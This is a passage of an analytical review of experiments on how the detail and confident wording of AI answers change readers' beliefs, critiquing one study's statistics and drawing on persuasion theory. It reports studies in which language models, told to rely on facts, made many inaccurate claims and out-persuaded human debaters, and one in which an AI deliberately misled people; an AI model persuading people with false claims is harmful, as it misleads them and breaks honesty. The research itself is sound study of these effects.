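Shifts also grew by about 0.15 points per trial, or about 3.5 points over the 24 trials, which is nearly as much as the estimated effect of detail. Participants may have come to trust the AI more, or become more willing to move the slider. They never learned whether the AI's answers were correct, so feedback can't explain the increase.

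In 712 trials, or 9.8%, participants misread which side the AI's answer supported. In the factual trials this could happen because the AI answered a question rather than judging the claim. A reader judging the claim that London hosted the 2016 Games would see an answer naming Rio and have to infer that it contradicted the claim. People with weaker initial beliefs made more of these mistakes. Neither the detail nor the tone of the answers had a detectable effect on the mistakes.

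### Movement away from the AI

Participants moved away from the AI's actual position in 1,407 trials, or 19.3%. Wu and colleagues report the number of these deviations for each combination of detail and confidence. The percentages they give beside these counts are shares of all deviations, though they also call them rates. The table gives the actual rates, which assume 1,216 trials for each combination:

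| Confidence | Low detail | High detail | Both levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 279 (22.9%) | 274 (22.5%) | 553 (22.7%) |
| Medium | 227 (18.7%) | 202 (16.6%) | 429 (17.6%) |
| High | 201 (16.5%) | 224 (18.4%) | 425 (17.5%) |

Participants deviated most often after hedged answers, and about equally often after plain and emphatic ones. Detail made almost no difference overall. Participants deviated 707 times after brief answers and 700 times after detailed ones.

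The text of the paper gives the deviation rate after high-confidence answers as 45.1%, which is almost certainly a misprint for 17.5%. A rate of 45.1% would require nearly 1,100 deviations in about 2,432 trials, but the researchers counted 425. Their rates for low and medium confidence match the counts.

Their statistical result for deviations also seems to be wrong. They write that medium confidence made deviations more likely than low confidence, with a coefficient of 0.76 and a standard error of 0.18. But deviations were less common after medium-confidence answers, so the coefficient should probably be negative. Both numbers are identical to those for switches, and nearly the same sentence about "overconfidence" follows them in both places. The researchers probably copied the passage from the section on switches and forgot to change it. In their discussion, they conclude that low confidence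 made deviations more common, which fits the counts.

The counts give no sign that emphatic answers drove away more readers than plain answers did. The uncorrected deviation rate of 45.1% would have suggested that emphatic answers provoked a backlash.

Misreading the AI's position explains many of the deviations. Participants moved away from the AI's actual position in 75% of trials in which they had misread it, compared with 13% of other trials. When the researchers reclassified responses by the side participants thought the AI had taken, the deviation rate fell from 19.3% to 12.2%. They suggest that hedged answers may have caused deviations partly by confusing readers about the AI's position. Their analysis gives little support for this, since participants misread 246 low-confidence answers and 248 high-confidence ones.

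### What the coefficients compare

Wu and colleagues describe their results as "main effects" of detail and confidence, but the coefficients probably have a narrower meaning. Their model lets the effect of tone depend on detail, and uses low confidence and low detail as the reference levels. Leaving out the other terms, the prediction is:

b₀ + b_M·M + b_H·H + b_D·D + b_MD·M·D + b_HD·H·D

Here M is 1 for medium confidence, H is 1 for high confidence and D is 1 for high detail, and each is otherwise 0. For a brief answer, D is 0, so changing the tone from low to medium confidence adds b_M. For a detailed answer, the same change adds b_M + b_MD. The average effect of medium confidence over both levels of detail is therefore b_M + b_MD/2. The effect of detail is b_D in low-confidence answers, and its average over all three tones is b_D + (b_MD + b_HD)/3.

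Under the standard coding the researchers describe, the coefficient of 5.84 points for medium confidence applies to brief answers, and the coefficient of 3.72 points for detail applies to hedged answers. In the raw means, which average over both levels of detail, medium confidence is 5.0 points above low confidence. The researchers found no significant interaction, so the average effects may be close to the printed coefficients, but not necessarily equal to them.

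Mean reported influence was slightly higher after medium-confidence answers than after high-confidence ones (63.1 against 61.9), but the coefficient for medium confidence is smaller (3.50 against 6.02). The researchers may have swapped the coefficients by mistake, or high-confidence answers may have had more influence than medium-confidence ones when they were brief and less when they were detailed.

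The researchers also didn't report a direct comparison between medium and high confidence. Medium confidence significantly increased switches compared with low confidence, and high confidence did not. This doesn't by itself show that medium and high confidence differed from each other, because two similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

The printed numbers allow a rough comparison of medium and high confidence for brief answers. Shifts were 5.84 − 3.42 = 2.42 points larger with medium confidence than with high confidence. Each combination of tone and detail had the same number of trials, so the standard error of this difference should also be about 1.16, which gives a p-value of about .04. For switches, if the coefficient for high confidence was not significant and had a standard error near 0.18, it must have been below about 0.35. That would put it at least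 0.41 below the coefficient for medium confidence, a difference of more than two standard errors.

So plain wording probably had more effect than emphatic wording in brief answers, but the evidence isn't strong. The researchers had predicted that more confidence would produce more change, so preregistration gives this comparison little protection against a chance finding, and the calculation doesn't adjust for the number of comparisons one could make. Their model also assumes that detail and tone affect every participant in the same way. If some people react to emphatic wording much more than others do, the standard errors understate the uncertainty. The published coefficients don't allow the same comparison for detailed answers.

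The paper's main finding, that detailed answers with medium confidence changed beliefs most, is partly an inference. Detail and medium confidence each had an effect, and the researchers detected no interaction between them, but they don't report the average shift or switch rate for each of the six combinations. They chose a sample size to detect an interaction of −0.6 in switches, which would cancel most of the benefit of adding detail to a medium-confidence answer. They could easily have missed a smaller interaction, and they write that the combined effect was "weaker than expected". Detailed, medium-confidence answers may well have changed beliefs most, but the published figures don't show by how much.

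Another problem is that the switch measure counts crossings away from the AI's side as well as crossings to it. Agreement with the AI rose by about 16 percentage points on average over the two tasks, while participants crossed to the AI's side in 21% of trials. These published figures imply that participants crossed away from the AI in about 5% of trials, so roughly one switch in five was in the wrong direction for a measure of persuasion. Judged by the side participants thought the AI had taken, only about one switch in ten was in the wrong direction.

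The coefficients for switches therefore describe how likely people were to change sides in either direction. The researchers also calculated how often participants switched when the AI opposed them, which is a better measure of persuasion, but they plotted these rates without modeling them separately. Repeating the analysis with those trials alone would be worthwhile, especially because deviations were more common after hedged answers. If more people switched away from the AI's side after hedged answers, the switch measure would understate how much more persuasive the plain and emphatic answers were.

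Other researchers could settle most of these questions quickly with the original data. Wu and colleagues state that they submitted the data and their analysis code as supplementary material. They released the paper in November 2025. Saarland University's *Paper at HAXD'26* announced that Zekun Wu would present it in Valencia at a conference on human–AI interaction, which UCLouvain's *Call for papers* (2025) scheduled for 9–12 June 2026. In August 2026 the research group's publication list at Saarland University still linked only to the 2025 text, with no corrected version or dataset.

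### What the experiment did not measure

The experiment can show that different wordings produced different amounts of change, but it gives little direct evidence of how readers arrived at their new ratings. The researchers did not ask participants to list their thoughts after each answer. At the end of the session they asked one open question about which aspects of the answers had influenced people, which required participants to recall 24 different answers. The paper doesn't report the replies.

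The researchers also did not measure or vary argument quality. Detailed answers had more facts, statistics and citations, but nobody pretested whether these were good reasons to accept the conclusion. An answer about the Olympics could count as detailed by including figures about athletes and votes that add little to the evidence that the Games took place in Rio. Because facts, statistics and citations increased together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

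The researchers also did not measure involvement, or how much participants cared about each topic. Participants received random claims and played imaginary roles, so many of the topics probably mattered little to them, though some people may have cared a great deal about particular opinions. Initial belief strength is a poor substitute for involvement, since a person can be sure of a fact that doesn't matter to her.

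Participants gave their second rating immediately after reading the answer, so the data can't show whether the changes lasted. The researchers acknowledge this, but still suggest in their discussion that the new beliefs "could persist well beyond a single decision point".

Shipton, Hartley and colleagues have proposed experiments that would fill some of these gaps. Drawing on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, they plan to vary the confidence, depth and accuracy of ChatGPT-style answers, and to record people's biometric responses and reported trust. The biometric measurements could show when readers pay closer attention, but probably not whether they are weighing an answer's arguments or wondering how far to trust the AI. Researchers would still need to ask people what they were thinking.

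## Whether detail works as an argument or as a cue

Wu and colleagues estimated that detailed answers moved beliefs nearly four points further than brief ones, but detail can persuade people for different reasons, as can a long list of product benefits in marketing. Pozharliev (2025), in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness*, gives two explanations for why messages with more arguments persuade customers better. Customers may have more information to consider, or they may follow a simple rule such as "the more arguments, the better". The Elaboration Likelihood Model allows a third possibility, that detail changes how hard people think about the rest of the message.

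### One answer in three roles

Suppose the Olympics reader, who starts at 35%, gets a longer answer than before. It names Rio as the host and adds that Rio beat Madrid by 66 votes to 32, that about 11,000 athletes competed and that the Games had 306 events. It cites the *Encyclopedia Britannica* and the International Olympic Committee. After reading it, she moves to 80%.

If she treats the details as arguments, she considers what each one has to do with the claim. The vote has a lot to do with it, because a city that won the final round almost certainly went on to host the Games. The numbers of athletes and events have little to do with it, because they would have been much the same in London or Madrid. By Bayes' rule, each detail should multiply her odds on Rio by

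P(detail | Rio was the host) / P(detail | Rio was not the host)

This ratio is well above 1 for the vote and close to 1 for the athletes and events. The citations also matter, because the vote is evidence only if the answer reports it correctly, and she may think an error less likely when the answer names a source anyone could check. A reader who weighs the details this way should change her belief about as much even if the answer leaves out the athletes and events.

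If she treats the details as a cue, she notices several figures and two respectable names, and concludes that a claim with so much supporting detail is probably right. The details about athletes and events then persuade her as much as the vote does, and figures on ticket sales would have worked just as well.

The details might instead prompt her to think. She takes the figures as a sign that the answer is worth reading carefully, and she recalls the opening ceremony. Her own memory then accounts for most of the change in her belief. Similar details could have made an answer that named London less persuasive, because they would have made her more likely to remember that London hosted the Games in 2012.

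Taking detail as a sign of knowledge is reasonable. A friend who can give the exact vote count probably knows which city won. The inference is less safe with a language model, which can produce a precise figure whether or not the figure is correct.

Petty and Cacioppo's cigarette advertisement, with its "20 reasons", is ambiguous in the same way. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, they expected that older smokers who found good health information in the list would change their attitudes fairly permanently, and that the list's length would make teenage non-smokers like the brand, but only for a moment. People also disagree about which details have merit. Snyder and DeBono (1985) showed people advertisements for a mint-flavoured coffee. Some advertisements described its flavours, and others promised a cosy evening. People who cared about the image they conveyed would pay more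 after seeing the cosy version, while others would pay more after the description. Petty and Cacioppo counted both groups as following the central route, because each judged the coffee by what mattered to them.

### Three reasons or nine

Petty and Cacioppo tested the two roles of quantity in an experiment published in 1984. *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), a Japanese overview of their work, describes the design. Petty and Cacioppo randomly assigned 168 university students to read a message with three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, in favour of the graduation exam they had used in 1981. As in 1981, half the students expected to face the exam themselves.

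Petty and Cacioppo again chose the arguments by pretest, and matched the strong and weak ones on other qualities, such as difficulty. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exams. One weak argument was that requiring the exams for graduate students but not undergraduates resembled racial discrimination. The students rated the proposal on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish, and then listed their thoughts.

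Students who would never face the exam were persuaded more by nine arguments than by three, and the quality of the arguments made no reliable difference. Among students who expected to face it, quality mattered, and the effect of number depended on quality. Nine strong arguments persuaded these students more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones, so number had no overall effect. They seem to have judged the arguments individually, so each extra strong argument gave them another reason to agree and each extra weak one gave them something else to object to.

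If a longer version of an AI answer adds more good details, careful and careless readers should both find it more persuasive. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of reader with an experiment that only adds good details.

Other experiments on the number of arguments have had less clear results. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, gave people either two or six arguments. Highly involved people changed their opinions more after six, which fits the 1984 results if the arguments were good. The number made no difference to less involved people, although on Petty and Cacioppo's account they are the ones who should use it as a cue. Chaiken also varied how likeable the communicator was, and the less involved people may have relied on that instead.

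In 1987, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reported another comparison of nine arguments with three. To make sure that some students were involved, the researchers let them vote on their own final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant main effect. The arguments were of moderate quality, so involved students had little reason to respond more to nine than to three, but uninvolved students still should have. A test of the main effect averages over all the students, so it could easily miss an effect limited to the uninvolved ones.

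Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested something closer to what people usually mean by a detailed answer. They kept the number of arguments at three and varied how much detail each one had. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 80, but both versions made essentially the same points, and students in a pretest rated them as similarly strong.

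The researchers asked 120 psychology students to list what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done about it. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation. The strong version of the interview included evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal* that environmental rules slow economic growth. The weak version included the argument that a nuclear war would leave nobody to enjoy the environment anyway.

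The table gives the students' opinions afterwards on a 15-point scale, adjusted for their opinions beforehand. Higher numbers mean less support for preservation, and therefore more persuasion:

| Students' knowledge | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

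Among the students who could list least, long messages were about 1.5 points more persuasive than short ones, and strong arguments did no better than weak ones. Among those who could list most, length made a difference of only about 0.1 points, while strong arguments were about 1.1 points more persuasive than weak ones. The students' written thoughts also fit this pattern. Those who knew more wrote more about the content of the arguments, while those who knew least tended to write general remarks such as "His ideas were OK".

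The statistical support is weaker than the table suggests. Each figure is based on 8 to 14 students. Length had a significant effect within the low-knowledge group, but the effect was not significantly larger there than in the other groups (p < .17). The test of whether the effect of argument strength differed between groups fell just short of significance (p < .07).

Students with little knowledge rated the strong messages as considerably more valid than the weak ones, but their opinions did not follow those ratings. Students at every level of knowledge rated the speaker as slightly more expert when his message was long (p = .05). A detailed answer may therefore improve a reader's impression of an AI system even if she judges the claim on its merits.

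These results suggest that detail was probably a cue for at least some of Wu and colleagues' participants, who were judging factual claims chosen for being unfamiliar. The comparison is loose, though, because the detailed AI answers added facts, whereas Wood and colleagues' long messages mostly expanded on the same facts.

### The test for telling the roles apart

Persuasion researchers usually separate the roles by varying the quality of the details as well as their number:

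| Role of the details | Strong details compared with weak ones | Effect of adding strong details | Effect of adding weak details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments that readers weigh | Much more persuasive | More persuasion | Less persuasion, or no gain |
| Cue | About equally persuasive | More persuasion | More persuasion |
| Prompt to think harder | Depends on what else the answer contains | More persuasion if the rest is convincing | Less persuasion if the rest is unconvincing |

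Adding weak details is the most informative comparison, because if three pointless statistics make an answer more convincing, readers can't have been weighing what the statistics prove. Adding strong details is the least informative, because all three roles can then increase persuasion.

To find out whether detail prompts thought, researchers need to vary the details and the main argument separately. They could add the same figures to a good explanation and a bad one, choosing figures that don't change the strength of either argument. If the figures make people think harder, the good explanation should become more persuasive and the bad one less persuasive. If the figures act as a cue, both should become more persuasive.

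In the Olympics case, the researchers could compare an answer that gives the vote with one that has the same number of statistics but gives only the numbers of athletes and events. They would also need to vary how much thought readers give the question, for example by paying some of them for accuracy. Readers with more reason to think should respond more to the vote and less to the irrelevant figures.

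### Whether the test is reliable

The main objection to this test concerns how researchers decide which arguments are strong. In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe argued that sorting arguments by the thoughts they provoke is "not a defensible treatment of argument quality", because it refers only to the arguments' effects rather than an independent standard. If researchers then report that strong arguments persuade people who think hard, they have discovered very little. He likened such a result to the statement "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried" in a 1990 passage quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002).

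O'Keefe also pointed out that the definition protects the theory from being disproved. When strong arguments do no better than weak ones among people who should be thinking hard, researchers can always conclude that the arguments weren't strong or that the people weren't thinking hard.

This objection applies to only part of the test. The pretest guarantees, at most, that strong arguments will do better than weak ones among people who think about them. It doesn't guarantee the two predictions that distinguish an argument from a cue, so those could have failed. One is that the advantage of strong arguments will shrink when the issue stops mattering to people, and in 1981 it did shrink. The other is that uninvolved people will be more persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three.

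O'Keefe thought the strong messages were better by ordinary standards, partly because their evidence was more relevant to their conclusions. Dutch researchers tested this in *A Normative And Empirical Approach* by having two judges examine 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments with a list of critical questions, such as whether something else could explain a rise in grades. The answers counted against the weak arguments 25% of the time and against the strong ones only 3% of the time, so the pretest had picked out arguments that were in fact better.

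*The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988) made a more damaging criticism. It argued that "argument quality" combined two things. Argument strength is how probable it is that a proposal will have the claimed consequence, and argument valence is how desirable that consequence is. If someone argues that an exam will raise starting salaries, the strength depends on the evidence that it will, and the valence depends on the appeal of a higher salary. When Areni and Lutz asked people to rate Petty and Cacioppo's messages, the strong and weak versions differed in valence but not in strength.

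The Dutch judges did find differences in strength, which suggests that ordinary readers had missed them. To test this, the researchers wrote new messages about an oral graduation exam. The promised benefits stayed the same, and only the quality of the evidence changed. In one weak version, grades had risen by 34% after the exam was introduced, but the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials at the same time. In another, the evidence for higher starting salaries came from a single hotel and catering school.

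Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen each read one of these messages. The better evidence didn't persuade them more, even when they expected to take the exam themselves. Only 2 of the 302 positive or negative thoughts they wrote down mentioned the flaws in the evidence. With 15 students reading each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The students who expected to take the exam also reported only somewhat more involvement than the others. But the small sample doesn't explain why hardly anyone mentioned the flaws.

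The same researchers, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, reached a similar result in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a later experiment that varied strength, valence and involvement separately. More desirable consequences made the text more persuasive, but better evidence did not. Involvement did not change either result, contrary to what Petty and Cacioppo would predict.

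These findings matter more for AI answers than for arguments about exams. Statistics and citations mostly bear on whether a claim is true, and a purely factual claim has no valence. It is neither good nor bad news that Rio hosted the Games. Readers would therefore have to notice the kind of flaw that the Dutch students missed. If irrelevant statistics persuade people as well as relevant ones, readers may have used them as a cue, or they may have thought about them without seeing that they were irrelevant. To find out, researchers would need to ask readers what they were thinking.

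The wider evidence for the test, including Carpenter's meta-analysis, is moderately good. Many Labs 3 did not find the predicted pattern for need for cognition, which led to the kind of dispute that O'Keefe had described. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) blamed the procedure and tested that explanation by running the Many Labs procedure alongside a revised one. The predicted pattern appeared only with the revised procedure. A later attempt at nine sites found the pattern again, but the effect was much smaller.

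The effect of argument strength also seems to depend on how much people know about the topic. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, describes earlier results on involvement as "somewhat unstable". In its first experiment, involvement increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones only among people who said they knew little about the topic. In Wood and colleagues' experiment, strong arguments had a reliable advantage only among people who knew a lot. These results don't strictly conflict, because the first is about the effect of involvement and the second is about the effect of argument strength, but they make it hard to predict who will respond to the quality of an AI's evidence.

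### Conversations packed with facts

The largest body of evidence on detail in AI persuasion comes from political conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models. The models tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

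For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight instructions for the model. One was simply to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values or to concentrate on facts and evidence. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving people 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. The next-best instruction moved people only 1.4 points more than the simple one.

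The researchers then used GPT-4o, validated by professional fact-checkers, to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion. On average, each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the correlation across instructions was 0.76. That correlation rests on only eight instructions, and its uncertainty interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The instructions also differed in much more than the number of claims. A model that tells a moving story is doing something different from one that cites unemployment figures, even if both make the same number of claims.

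Another result suggests that the number of claims isn't the whole explanation. In one experiment, open-source models generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 1.15 claims per conversation and raised persuasion by 2.32 points. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The chosen replies may have contained better claims or been more persuasive for reasons unrelated to facts.

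The models were less accurate when they made more claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions, according to the summary in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). It also made more than 25 claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with the others. At those rates of accuracy, 25 claims would have included about 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate ones, while 10 claims would have included about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones. People who heard more false claims therefore also heard roughly twice as many true ones, so these figures don't show that people responded to the quantity of information and ignored its quality.

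Accuracy is also different from argument quality as Petty and Cacioppo define it. Someone who reads that a policy cut waiting times by 40%, and doesn't know the figure is invented, has a good reason to support the policy. She can weigh it carefully, connect it with what she knows about hospitals and change her mind by the central route. So a false statistic can be a strong argument, just as the number of Olympic athletes can be a weak one even when it's accurate. The researchers varied only how much the model relied on claims. To distinguish arguments from cues, they would have had to vary whether those claims supported the conclusion.

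In a later series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited how much an AI could write. They compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had each spent about eight hours researching the issues. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began almost at once. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

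The researchers then restricted the AI to replies of about 51 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. It made fewer claims and did no better than debaters whom the researchers had coached for another eight hours (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). An unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the restricted one. Conversations with the two were almost equally long, at 6.5 and 6.4 turns, so the unrestricted AI's advantage didn't come from longer conversations.

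Here the researchers changed the amount of information experimentally, which is an improvement on comparing prompts, but they also changed several other things. A 51-word reply contains fewer facts, looks less thorough and leaves less room to explain how a fact supports a conclusion. A delay of a minute and a half may also make a conversation partner seem less capable. The comparison therefore can't show whether the extra claims worked as arguments or whether their number served as a cue.

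The coaching results add a little evidence. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation than before, an increase of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the rise was not clearly different from zero. At the earlier rate of 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would add about half a point, which this comparison was far too imprecise to detect. The result therefore doesn't count against the idea that more claims persuade more.

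The AI's advantage over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points for those at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 for those at the 75th. Wood and colleagues would probably expect this if abundant detail served as a cue, since their least knowledgeable students responded most to length. But people who know little also have more to learn from an informative conversation, since more knowledgeable people may have already taken its facts into account.

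*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that people are less persuaded when they learn that a chatbot intends to persuade them. The chatbot had no information about which participants had received this disclosure, so there is no reason to think it gave them worse facts. If people had judged those facts purely on their merits, the warning should have made little difference. It could have made them distrust the source or look harder for objections. Petty and Cacioppo list such warnings among the factors that affect how much people think and in which direction, so the result fits a change in either cues or elaboration.

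### Missing facts, false explanations and irrelevant citations

Some experiments have altered the details themselves. Costello and colleagues had language models debate with people who believed conspiracy theories, and instructed some of the models to argue without facts or evidence. Conversations with those models did not reduce belief in the theories as the others had, so the effect seems to have depended on facts. The most natural reading is that believers weighed the counter-evidence, especially since the models could address each person's own reasons for believing. But removing the facts also makes a case look less well supported, and believers may have responded to that appearance instead. Separating these explanations would require replacing the relevant facts with equally precise but irrelevant ones.

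Danry and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge news headlines with help from an AI that sometimes misled them. False explanations changed people's beliefs more than bare statements that mislabeled a headline as true or false. Explanations whose conclusions didn't follow from their premises were less credible and misled people less. This is fairly good evidence that readers were weighing the content, since an invalid explanation can look as detailed as a valid one. It also suggests that people, unlike the students in Nijmegen, can notice some flaws in reasoning. Participants had more trouble when the reasoning was valid but the facts were false, as one would expect of careful readers who can't check them.

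The best evidence that details can be a cue concerns citations. Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of which were random and unrelated to the answer. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. A random citation gives a reader no reason to accept an answer, so its effect must come from its presence. However, Ding and colleagues measured trust, and a rise in trust doesn't establish how much people's beliefs changed.

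In Ding and colleagues' study, people who opened the citations trusted the answers less. They may have found that the sources didn't support the text. The citations would then have worked as a cue until people examined them, and as an argument against the answer afterward. Or people may have opened the citations because they already had doubts. Participants chose whether to check, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

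## How confident wording affects persuasion

An AI can sound more or less sure without changing its facts. "It might be Rio", "It was Rio" and "It was undoubtedly Rio" all name the same city, so readers have to decide how much weight to give the wording. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, plain answers changed beliefs most, emphatic ones somewhat less and hedged ones least. Expressed confidence, like detail, can affect readers in several ways, but few of these would produce that order.

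### Five roles for expressed confidence

Confidence may simply be a cue. The Olympics reader notices that the answer sounds sure, applies a rule such as "people who sound sure are usually right" (the confidence heuristic), and accepts Rio without considering anything else. If she follows this rule, "undoubtedly" should persuade her more than a plain statement, and a hedge less.

She might also treat the wording as evidence of how reliable the answer is. What matters then is how often the AI uses each kind of wording when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose she would otherwise think the answer 60% likely to be correct, and believes that the AI follows this invented pattern:

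| Wording | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Her estimate after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| Plain | 50% | 30% | 71% |
| Emphatic | 30% | 10% | 82% |

Her estimates follow from Bayes' rule. An emphatic answer, for example, multiplies her odds by 30/10, or 3. But suppose she thinks 30% of the AI's wrong answers are emphatic, the same share as for its right answers, and only 40% are hedged. Then an emphatic answer gives her no evidence either way, and her estimate stays at 60%. A plain answer still raises it to 71%, and a hedged one lowers it to 43%. Wu and colleagues found the same order, so a reader could respond this way without being careless or irritable. This example doesn't show whether AI systems use confident wording this badly.

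A reader may become suspicious of emphasis even if she knows nothing about the AI's record. People usually state what they know plainly, so insisting on a fact can suggest that somebody doubts it. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regarded moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect of reflective thinking disappeared when the situation was very certain, as the location of a past Olympics presumably is. If readers of AI answers are similar, emphasis should lose more of its persuasive effect for opinions than for facts, but Wu and colleagues did not report whether it did.

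Tone could also surprise readers into examining the arguments more closely. Someone who expects an AI to sound sure may pay more attention when it hedges. Hedging would then make good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so.

Emphatic wording might instead feel like pressure. Jack Brehm introduced the term "reactance" in 1966 for people's urge to resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom to choose. Wu and colleagues suggest that a neutral tone may persuade people "without triggering resistance", but they did not measure resistance. Their participants moved away from the AI's position about equally often after plain and emphatic answers, which gives this explanation little support. "Undoubtedly" is also mild pressure, because it only expresses how sure the speaker is, whereas experiments on reactance often use messages that tell people what they must do.

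The remaining role is to affect how much readers trust their own thoughts. According to the self-validation hypothesis of Petty, Briñol and Tormala (2002), people's thoughts about a message affect their attitudes more when they feel confident that those thoughts are right. In some of their experiments, people wrote down their thoughts about a strong or weak message, then recalled occasions when they had felt either confident or doubtful. Recalling confidence made the strong message more persuasive and the weak one less so, because people relied more on their thoughts about the message.

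An AI's confident tone might have a similar effect. If the Olympics reader faintly remembers an opening ceremony in Rio, "undoubtedly" could make her trust that memory. A confident tone could also, in principle, strengthen an objection. Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2006) found that an expert source could make a weak message less persuasive, apparently because it gave people more confidence in their unfavourable thoughts. A confident tone may not do this, since hearing a confident opponent might just as easily make people doubt their objections. Timing is also a problem, because self-validation requires readers to have thoughts already, and a phrase such as "I can confidently say that" usually comes before the answer.

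The five roles make different predictions for the three tones:

| Role | Low confidence (hedged) | Medium confidence (plain) | High confidence (emphatic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Least persuasive | In between | Most persuasive |
| Evidence of reliability | Least persuasive, if readers associate hedges with errors | More persuasive | Most persuasive if readers trust the emphasis, but possibly less than plain if they don't |
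| Surprise | More scrutiny if readers expect an expert | Little extra scrutiny | More scrutiny if readers expect a non-expert |
| Pressure | Little resistance | Little resistance | Most resistance, especially from readers who disagree |
| Self-validation | Readers' own thoughts count for less | No particular effect | Readers' own thoughts count for more, whether they favour the answer or not |

Plain answers persuaded readers most, emphatic answers less, and hedged answers least. If confidence worked only as a cue that an answer was right, emphatic answers should have done at least as well as plain ones. Feeling pressured by emphatic wording could explain why they did worse, but not why hedged answers did worst. The two effects together could produce the observed order, and so could a belief that AI systems sound more certain than they should.

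### Whether experts persuade more when they sound unsure

One well-known finding seemed to explain why emphatic AI answers become less persuasive. In three experiments, Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) gave people persuasive messages from sources who differed in expertise and in how certain they sounded. Experts were more persuasive when they expressed uncertainty, and non-experts when they expressed certainty. Karmarkar and Tormala proposed that people expect experts to be sure and non-experts to be unsure, and that a source who violates this expectation surprises them, which makes them more involved in the message.

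Many people may think of a chatbot as a kind of expert, since it answers questions on almost any subject and often cites sources. If so, they would expect it to sound confident, and an emphatic answer would not catch their attention. An answer that expressed a little doubt might interest them more.

The evidence for this effect is now weak. FORRT lists one replication of the 2010 study, by Løhre and colleagues (2024), and records it as a failure. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data. They repeated the second of the original experiments, in which people read a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 participants. The effect of certainty did not depend on expertise in the way that Karmarkar and Tormala had found:

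| Source | Effect of sounding certain (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.52 |
| Non-expert | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.18 | 0.01 to 0.36 |

Here d is the difference between the average responses to certain and uncertain recommendations, in standard deviations. A d of 0.18 is small. If one person read the certain version and another read the uncertain one, the first would be more persuaded about 55% of the time. For experts, the effect is in the opposite direction from the 2010 result, and its interval excludes zero. The difference between the effects for experts and non-experts was not reliable, so the replication doesn't show that certainty helps experts more.

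Løhre and colleagues also extended the design to control for the reason the source gave for being sure or unsure. Neither that reason nor the reader's need for closure (a preference for definite answers) changed the effect of certainty. Another estimate of the overall effect from the same project was 0.25 (interval 0.12 to 0.37). These results support the confidence heuristic, the idea that sounding sure helps any source a little.

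A single failed replication doesn't refute all three original experiments. But even if the 2010 finding had held up, it would not explain the results for AI answers very well. If readers regard the AI as an expert, the finding predicts that hedged answers will persuade them most, but those answers persuaded them least. If readers regard it as a non-expert, the finding predicts that emphatic answers will persuade them most. It doesn't predict an advantage for plain answers in either case.

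The replication compared a certain recommendation with an uncertain one and had no plain version in between, so it leaves open whether too much emphasis makes a recommendation less persuasive. Its result is compatible with plain AI answers being more persuasive than emphatic ones, as long as both are more persuasive than hedged ones.

### Experiments on hedged AI answers

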